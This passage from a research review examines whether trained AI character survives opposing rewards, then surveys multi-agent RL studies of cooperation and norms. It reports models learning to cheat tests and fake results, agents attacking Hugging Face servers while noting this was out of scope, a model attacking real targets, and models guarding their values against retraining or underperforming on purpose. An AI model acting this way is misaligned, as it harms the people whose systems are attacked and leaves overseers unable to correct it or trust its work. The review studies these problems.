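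The following table compares the studies by whether the later training opposed the trait or ignored it.

| Study | Anchor | Later training | What lasted | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khursheed and colleagues, harmful requests | Constitution taught by documents, answers and a judge | Opposed the rule against harm | Most of the honesty and the taste in cheese | Refusing disguised harmful requests |
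| Khursheed and colleagues, coding | The same | Opposed the rule against gaming tests | Less cheating on short written tasks | Honest work on coding tasks |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents about a charter | Opposed the charter in 2% of examples | Knowing and endorsing the charter | Following it |
| Colognese and Ward | Anti-cheating character taught by examples | Opposed it | Some resistance to cheating | Honest work in models that learned to cheat |
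| Jagadeesh and colleagues | RL on beneficial traits | Opposed good medical advice, ignored other subjects | Most good behaviour outside medicine | Much of the quality of medical advice |
| Schoen and colleagues | Training against scheming | Ignored it | Nearly all of the effect | A little of it |
| OpenAI | Documents about well-behaved AI | Ignored it | Better choices on questions close to the documents | Any clear benefit in realistic tasks |
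| Jose and Stastny, main experiment | Documents that approved of reward hacking | Rewarded the hacking | No benefit found | Protection against wider misconduct |
| Jose and Stastny, separate model | Other documents that linked reward hacking to an ethical outlook | Rewarded the hacking | The link, since models that learned to hack adopted the outlook | Nothing reported |

The studies disagree much less once we separate traits that later training opposed from traits it ignored. Traits weakened badly when later training directly rewarded the opposite behaviour. Schoen and colleagues' training did not do this, and neither did the later RL in Kutasov and colleagues' work, which rewarded harmlessness and so supported the trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model fits both parts of this pattern, since it lost much of its good medical advice but kept most of its good conduct elsewhere.

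In an OpenAI experiment, whether a model was trained on documents about good or bad AI behaviour made little difference after RL outside multiple-choice questions, even though nothing in the RL opposed good behaviour. OpenAI trained one copy of its model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on as many documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through RL on maths, coding and question answering. Afterwards, they still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents. But the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved alike in more varied conversations, and the three didn't differ significantly on average in tasks where they acted as agents.

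One explanation is that the documents gave the model only a weak character to begin with. It was trained on stories about how AI systems make choices, but had no further training in behaving well. In the experiments by Schoen, Jagadeesh and their colleagues, the models practised the desired behaviour, and it lasted better. It is harder to explain this way why loyalty to America faded, because Khursheed and colleagues' models had practised it too. The reason may be that little other human writing about AI systems connects an assistant's helpfulness with national loyalty, but nobody has tested that.

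In Jose and Stastny's main experiment, the documents approved of the behaviour that RL later rewarded, but the models still developed wider misconduct. Khursheed and colleagues' models also learned to cheat through RL, but showed almost none of the most extreme misconduct outside coding. A reward for one vice can therefore leave a model's other traits largely intact or damage many of them, and researchers can't yet predict which will happen.

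### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, the agents attacked the servers even though they noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

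The incident shows that capable agents can recognise a limit and cross it during a real task, which is more serious than choosing the wrong crew in an invented port. One might also expect agents whose training rewarded high scores to take an interest in the scorer. But nobody ran the same agents with different character training, or without the RL that might have worked against it, so the incident cannot show what caused the behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues say only that opposing rewards could be one factor.

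They also mention an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that the targets were simulated. This looks more like motivated reasoning, because the model described its situation in a way that made the attack acceptable. But it may have been an honest mistake, since targets in such evaluations usually are simulated. That explanation doesn't fit the OpenAI agents, at least where they stated in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

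### Drift in an agent that never stops learning

Each of these experiments ended. Khursheed and colleagues stopped after 120 rounds, and a company can stop training an assistant once it starts to deteriorate. The kind of agent Sutton wants would keep learning for as long as it was in use, and every update could change its character a little.

The KL formula can show how small changes add up. Developers who use a KL penalty have to choose a reference model for the agent to stay close to. If the reference is fixed, the penalty applies to everything the agent has learned since the start. Over many years this would hold back useful learning, so developers might prefer to update the reference after each round to the latest version they have tested.

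Suppose the agent originally fakes one result in 1,000, faking earns 0.1 points more than honest work, and $\beta$, the price of moving away from the reference, is 1. Each round of training then multiplies the odds of faking by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, relative to the reference. With a fixed reference, this happens only once, however many rounds there are. With a reference that moves after every round, the multiplications accumulate:

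$$\text{odds after } n \text{ rounds} = \text{original odds} \times e^{\,n g/\beta}$$

where $g$ is the extra reward for faking.

| Rounds of training | Rate of faking with a fixed reference | Rate of faking with a moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 12 | 0.11% | 0.33% |
| 60 | 0.11% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 96% |

If each round took a month, then after a year the agent would fake three results in 1,000, which a tester could easily miss. After five years it would fake more than a quarter of its results, even though each version would have behaved almost the same as the one before.

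The example assumes that faking earns slightly more in every round. If honest work earned 0.1 points more in half the rounds, the changes would cancel out, and if it earned more on average, the agent would become more honest. So lifelong learning can make an agent's character depend increasingly on what the agent is rewarded for, and less on what its developers taught it at the start, without necessarily ruining it.

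Learning can also stop on its own. Jose and Stastny used a form of RL in which the model tries the same problem several times and learns from the differences in reward between its attempts. Once every attempt was a successful cheat, there were no differences left to learn from, and the model's wider misconduct stopped increasing. An agent whose job stays the same might stabilise in the same way, with either good or bad habits. But an agent that keeps meeting new problems will keep finding differences in reward to learn from.

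A sufficiently capable agent might try to protect its present values. It cannot refuse an update, but it can influence what the update reinforces by choosing how to act. For example, an honest agent could avoid trying a profitable lie, so RL would have no lie to reward. Jose and Stastny note that increasingly capable models may guard their goals against training, or underperform on purpose when developers try to change them. Protecting its values in this way would make Turner's prediction more likely to come true, because the agent's early values would affect which experiences it learned from.

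Such resistance would be welcome in an agent with good values but dangerous in one with bad values, because the agent would also resist the training its developers use to correct it. Resistance also depends on the agent recognising a threat to its values, and the models that learned to answer harmful requests showed little sign of recognising one. In their reasoning, they concluded for each request that their rules did not apply. An agent could sincerely defend its values whenever it thought they applied and still lose them, because it came to think they applied in fewer and fewer cases.

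Developers would therefore need to test a lifelong learner's conduct repeatedly, in the same kinds of work where it earns its reward. Asking about its values or testing it on unrelated tasks would reveal little. Khursheed and colleagues' models were still fairly honest in short written tasks after learning to cheat at programming. Replaying earlier lessons might help, but their experiment suggests that conversations about a rule are a poor substitute for practice in following it. The researchers think mixing in multi-step tasks, or more material, might work better.

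All of the models in these experiments were first trained on human text. Gpt-oss-20b had learned how people talk about harm and honesty before Khursheed and colleagues wrote their first rule, which may be part of why some traits survived. If an agent were trained without text, opposing rewards might change its traits more easily, or its traits might be less connected, so that losing one would damage the others less. None of the experiments included such an agent, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.

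## Can character form in agents that never learned from human text?

For years, researchers have put agents with random initial weights into small simulated worlds and let them learn together. Some of these agents come to share work, follow rules and punish rule-breakers, although they have never processed any text.

People who think the right rewards and the right company are enough to form character can take encouragement from these results. Those who would keep language pretraining can accept all the results and still object that such agents lack the links between traits that a model picks up from human writing. An agent rewarded for sharing apples may learn only to share apples. Both sides agree that rewards can teach good behaviour, but they disagree about whether that behaviour ever broadens into a character.

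### Guilt and envy

One way to make an agent care how others are doing is to make its reward depend on theirs. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested this with groups of five agents in two apple-collecting games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody keeps clearing waste from the water supply, but an agent that leaves to clean misses the apples the others eat. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, each agent does best in the short term by grabbing apples, but the group does badly if everyone does so. Ordinary RL agents failed to solve either problem.

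Hughes and colleagues gave each agent the reward

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

where $r_i$ is what agent $i$ earned from apples and fines, and $N$ is the number of agents. The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for having less than the others, which is a crude form of envy. The $\beta$ term penalises it for having more, which is a crude form of guilt. Agents rarely eat at the same moment, so in practice the formula compared running totals in which older rewards gradually faded.

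Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleared large amounts of waste, and the group earned much more. Envy worked better in Harvest, where one envious agent in five was enough. Agents could fine each other, with the one imposing the fine losing 1 point and the one receiving it losing 50. The envious agent fined those that took too many apples. This saved the apple patches, but the group lost many points to fines.

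Guilt only works in the right company. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because cooperation broke down unless the whole group was prone to guilt. A simplified calculation in their paper helps to explain this. Suppose a free-rider earns $d$, a cooperator earns the smaller amount $c$, and a share $x$ of a large group cooperates. The free-rider is then $x(d-c)$ ahead of the average. If guilt costs it $k$ points for each point of that lead, it ends up with

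$$d - kx(d-c)$$

which is less than $c$ only when $kx$ is greater than 1. With $k$ at 2, free-riding stops paying once more than half the group cooperates. In a group made up entirely of free-riders, nobody is ahead and the guilt penalty is zero. An agent with this drive would therefore cooperate in a good group and free-ride in a bad one.

A smaller game produced behavior closer to generosity. Two agents were in separate rooms, with all the apples in one of them, and the agent there could press a button to send the apples it had not yet eaten to the other room. Ordinary agents kept the apples. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often, even though it could only reduce their own supply. But giving apples away also reduced their guilt penalty, which was still in force. The result suggests that the same reward works in several worlds. It doesn't show that a disposition learned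 in one world carries over to another, because Hughes and colleagues don't describe moving agents from Cleanup into this game.

### Rewarding influence

The guilt and envy rewards require agents to see what the others are earning, which is often impossible outside a simulation. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a reward that an agent can calculate just by watching what others do. They paid agents for changing each other's behaviour. The extra reward for agent $k$ is

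$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\big\|\,p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\right]$$

where $a_k$ is what agent $k$ did, $a_j$ is what agent $j$ does, and $s_j$ is $j$'s situation. The first probability takes $k$'s action into account. The second averages over everything $k$ might have done instead. The more these differ, the more influence $k$ had.

In both apple games, groups trained with this reward earned more in total than ordinary groups. In one run of Cleanup, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so the others could infer from its movements that there were apples they could not see. Jaques and colleagues also gave agents a channel for sending symbols to each other. Agents rewarded for influence used the symbols more consistently, and those that responded to messages most often tended to earn more from the task itself.

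This looks like honest signalling that developed without any human example. But Jaques and colleagues point out that their agents met repeatedly, so an agent that sent unreliable messages would have lost its influence as the others learned to ignore it. They say honesty might not develop between agents that meet only once.

They also warn that agents may influence each other without cooperating. Suppose an agent goes north half the time on average, but nine times in ten after seeing another agent head that way. The formula gives the other agent a reward of about 0.37, even if the first agent went north to escape a threat.

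In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), agents instead try to increase somebody's control over their own future. They behave selfishly or altruistically depending on whose control they try to increase, but the designers have to make that choice, just as they choose the values in a constitution.

### Norms learned from punishment

An agent could also learn how to behave from the disapproval of those around it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put eight agents at a time into a world with 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. The delay was too long for agents to work out which berry was poisonous, and groups without a rule never learned to avoid it.

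In other groups, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared to the others in a different colour. Any of them could then zap it with a beam, which took 35 points from the offender and gave the punisher a net 15. An agent that zapped an innocent one lost 20 points. The agents learned to punish offenders accurately before they learned to avoid the berry.

The rule let them benefit from knowledge that none of them had worked out. Köster and colleagues compare this to a custom in some Latin American communities of adding ash to the pot when cooking maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease, but the people who follow the custom generally can't explain it. Communities can therefore pass on some knowledge without text, at least when it can be stated as a rule about what to do.

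Adding a pointless rule against eating a harmless berry made the useful rule against eating poisonous ones easier to learn. Groups with both rules became better at avoiding poison, probably because the extra offences gave them more practice at punishing early in training. Some groups with only the useful rule later went back to zapping innocent agents, which didn't happen in groups with both. However, the pointless rule raised a group's total earnings only in the middle of training, because punishing reduces earnings.

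The designers helped these agents a lot by writing the rules, rewarding agents that punished offenders and automatically marking every offender. The mark stayed until another agent punished the offender, so no agent could break a rule in secret. An agent that could hide its offences would often have reason to break the rules. Eating the harmless forbidden berry earns 4 points and punishment takes away 35, so an agent that only maximizes points could gain by eating it whenever the chance of punishment was below about 11 per cent.

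*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives its agents no rules. In one game, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by agreeing on one, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of waste, where the group has to concentrate on clearing one.

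Each agent had a classifier, a small network trained on a public record of who had punished whom by zapping them. It predicted whether the group would punish what another agent was doing. Agents earned extra reward for zapping when their classifier predicted punishment, and lost reward for zapping when it didn't. Over 20 runs of the berry game and ten of the cleaning game, groups with classifiers coordinated better than groups without them and earned more, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Small patterns that arose by chance in early play grew into norms that the whole group enforced.

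Some groups settled on blue berries, which nobody preferred, so community feedback can evidently make a norm stable without making it good. Vinitsky and colleagues see this as realistic, since human norms can also be arbitrary or harmful. They acknowledge that in some games their method might produce only harmful norms.

The agents had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group, but none to follow the norms themselves. They followed the norms because the others would zap them if they didn't. They also couldn't hide what they had done, because each agent took on the colour of whatever it had last planted or cleaned, and could turn grey when it ate. This design would give an agent no reason to follow a norm when it was alone.

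Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze the classifiers partway through training. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose sharply at first and then fell. They are not sure why, but one possibility they suggest is that once everyone obeys a norm, the classifiers no longer see violations, so they forget what a violation looks like and the old behaviour returns. Sutton wants every part of an agent to keep learning, so his agents might forget norms in the same way.

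### Written norms and moral judges

Designers can also write norms directly into the reward of an agent that cannot read. Many of them use multi-objective RL, in which the agent receives a list of rewards instead of a single number. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) writes this as

$$\vec{R}(s, a, s') = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

where the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and ends up in state $s'$, and each $r$ scores the result on a different objective, such as finishing the job or keeping people safe. As Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues used rewards for values and norms to build an agent that respects both while still pursuing its own goals.

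Suppose a firefighting robot can work fast, which scores 10 for speed and 2 for care, or carefully, which scores 6 and 9. If designers weight the scores equally and add them, the careful plan wins by 15 to 12. But a faster method that scored 20 for speed and 2 for care would beat it. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that designers could instead require a minimum score for each virtue. With a minimum of 8 for care, no amount of speed could make up for carelessness. This would help with shortcuts whose reward exceeds their penalty, but not with carelessness that the care score fails to measure.

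Somebody also has to decide what counts as care. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have a program learn this from demonstrations, and they test the method in simulations of firefighting and of drivers choosing routes. *MORAL* (2022) similarly learns norms from experts' behaviour, then asks people about their preferences. These methods teach an agent about human values without requiring it to read, but the information still comes from people, so the agent isn't discovering values on its own.

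Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used a language model as a moral judge in 25 text adventure games by Infocom. They spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling actions as good or bad. The games' own rewards would teach an agent poor morals. In expert solutions, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral, and one game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard.

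The agent used RL to estimate how valuable each possible action was. Before the agent acted, a judge trained on everyday moral situations classified the action. If the action was classified as immoral, the agent's estimate of its value fell by 10 points, which in effect ruled it out. This reduced the average score for harm to others by 39 per cent, from 3.13 to 1.90 per game, and hardly affected progress. When the researchers' own labels replaced the judge, the harm score fell to 0.13, so most of the remaining harm came from the judge's mistakes.

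Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting half a point from the reward for each immoral action, so that the agent would learn to avoid such actions itself. Even with their own labels, this reduced harm only to 1.26, partly because the penalty was so much smaller. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that blocking an action works better than penalising it. The choice still matters for character, because blocking an action does not directly teach the agent that the action is bad. An agent that behaves well only because of the judge might behave badly without it.

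The agent depended on human text too, because its actions were proposed by GPT-2, an early language model that had been trained further on how people played other text games. The agents completed less than 4 per cent of the games on average. The experiment shows that a text-trained judge can steer an agent in a text game, but it provides little evidence about a robot that has never read anything.

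### Learning from human moves in Diplomacy

Agents can also learn from people without learning from text. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of 34 supply centres and usually negotiate between moves. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they can coordinate only through their moves.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA, an agent that learned without any human data. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full seven-player game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself. In a two-player contest, a strategy that no opponent can beat is good against everyone. With seven players, the best move depends on what the others expect, and DORA had probably learned conventions that only its copies shared.

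Researchers got better results by combining planning with a KL penalty for moving away from human play. Their agents predicted human moves at least as well as agents that only imitated people, and were much stronger players. Human data helped in this game because playing well depended on understanding how others play, although Silver and Sutton worry that such data holds agents back.

An agent trained this way has learned from people's moves without reading what they write. This makes it harder to argue that only text can give agents what they need from people. But fitting in with human players doesn't make an agent honest. People often betray their allies in Diplomacy, and an agent that stays close to human play will learn to do the same. Other researchers have tried to build agents that cooperate well with people without using human data, so DORA's failure may not be inevitable.

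### How the trained agents do on the three tests

These experiments show that agents can learn to cooperate and follow norms in small worlds, usually with rewards that researchers designed for those worlds or for very similar problems. They provide much less evidence about whether the agents have stable characters. The table covers the main experiments in the five studies that trained agents alongside each other or used a moral judge.

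| Study | Did the agent learn from human text? | Trait in a new world | Trait after the social reward or judge was removed | Trait when breaking it paid and nobody could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | No | Not tested; the same reward worked in other games | Not tested | Not tested; agents gave apples away, but with the guilt penalty still on |
| Jaques and colleagues | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; agents met repeatedly |
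| Köster and colleagues | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; offenders were marked |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | No | Not tested | Not tested; norms changed little after the classifiers were frozen, but the reward for punishing stayed on | Not tested; an agent's colour showed what it had done |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, through GPT-2 | Not tested for the agent; the judge had learned from situations outside the games | Not tested | Not tested; the judge checked every action |

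The researchers were mostly asking how cooperation begins, so they had little reason to run these tests. As a result, there is not yet a known example of a text-free agent that stayed honest or kind after the reward for it stopped, which would support the view that rewards are enough, or of a careful attempt that failed, which would count against it. DORA did badly with unfamiliar partners, but its designers were trying to make it win, not to give it good character.

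The worlds were also very simple. Agents saw a small grid of coloured squares, and most of their good behaviour consisted of cleaning, planting or leaving berries alone. None of this required them to recognise the same virtue in situations that look nothing alike, as people do when they see that hiding a fault in a used car and inflating a CV are both dishonest. An agent with a much larger network and more varied experience might learn to do this, or it might learn a separate habit for each situation.

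### An experiment to compare the four anchors

A fair comparison would test all four anchors in one world. One possibility is a simulated market where groups of eight agents grow food and sell it in closed crates. The seller knows whether the food is fresh, but the buyer finds out only after taking the crate home. Each seller has a green lamp to signal fresh food and a red one to signal spoiled food. At first, the simulation would set the lamps correctly so that agents could learn what the colours mean. Sellers would then control the lamps themselves, and researchers could count lies without interpreting any language. They could measure care separately by occasionally trapping an agent under fallen crates and seeing whether others stop work to free it.

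The researchers would train six kinds of group, each with the same reward for earning money.

| Group | How the agents start | What is meant to make them honest and caring |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | Random numbers | Nothing |
| Constitution | Random numbers | A language model scores a record of each day against written rules |
| Community | Random numbers | Buyers report on their food after opening it, and their reports adjust the reward function |
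| Social drives | Random numbers | Agents lose reward when they predict that another agent will suffer |
| Language pretraining | Trained on human text | A KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model |
| Human moves | Trained to imitate people playing the market game | A KL penalty for moving away from human play |

The last group is there to separate the effect of text from the effect of human behaviour. If it did as well as the group with language pretraining, text would not be essential. Agents that have read about markets would learn to trade faster, so the researchers should compare groups when they reach the same income rather than after the same amount of training.

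To test whether honesty appears in new situations, the researchers would move the trained agents to a frozen lake. One agent can see where the ice is thin and has to guide another across. The guide can keep the other agent's cargo if that agent falls in. There are no lamps or crates, so a habit of setting lamps correctly would not help. An agent that had learned not to mislead others should still choose a safe route.

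To test whether the agents' honesty lasts, they would switch off each anchor and train the agents on a hauling job that gives them no chance to lie. At regular intervals, they would pause learning, return the agents to the market, and measure how quickly their honesty faded.

The test of temptation needs more preparation, because each anchor fails to cover some situations. The judge reads a record that leaves out sales made at night. Some buyers are travellers who never come back to complain. Agents with social drives learn to recognise suffering in others they can see, so they may not respond to a buyer who orders from far away. Every group should face all three situations in the test, and occasionally in training too. Without that training, an agent might stay honest in the test only because it had never had a chance to learn that these situations are exceptions.

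Suppose a seller gains 5 points by passing off spoiled food as fresh, and loses 10 if the buyer complains. Local buyers complain nine times in ten, so lying to them loses 4 points on average, while lying to a traveller, who never complains, gains 5. An agent that had learned only to avoid complaints would be honest with local buyers and cheat travellers. The researchers could then raise the gain from 5 to 50, to see whether agents that had been honest would start to lie. Finally, they could continue training with these rewards and no anchor, and record how long each group stayed honest.

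Agents in a group learn from each other, so eight agents in one market count as one result. If the rate of honesty typically varied by about 20 percentage points between runs of the same kind, researchers would need roughly 16 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference. The total for all six kinds would be 96 runs, which is practical with small networks but would be expensive with large language models.

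If the agents with social drives guided others safely across the ice and kept doing so long after their drives were switched off, that would be strong evidence that character can form without human text. If all the groups without human data failed, the result would be harder to interpret. The rewards might have been badly designed, or a market and a lake might offer too little experience for any agent to learn how honesty in one relates to honesty in the other.
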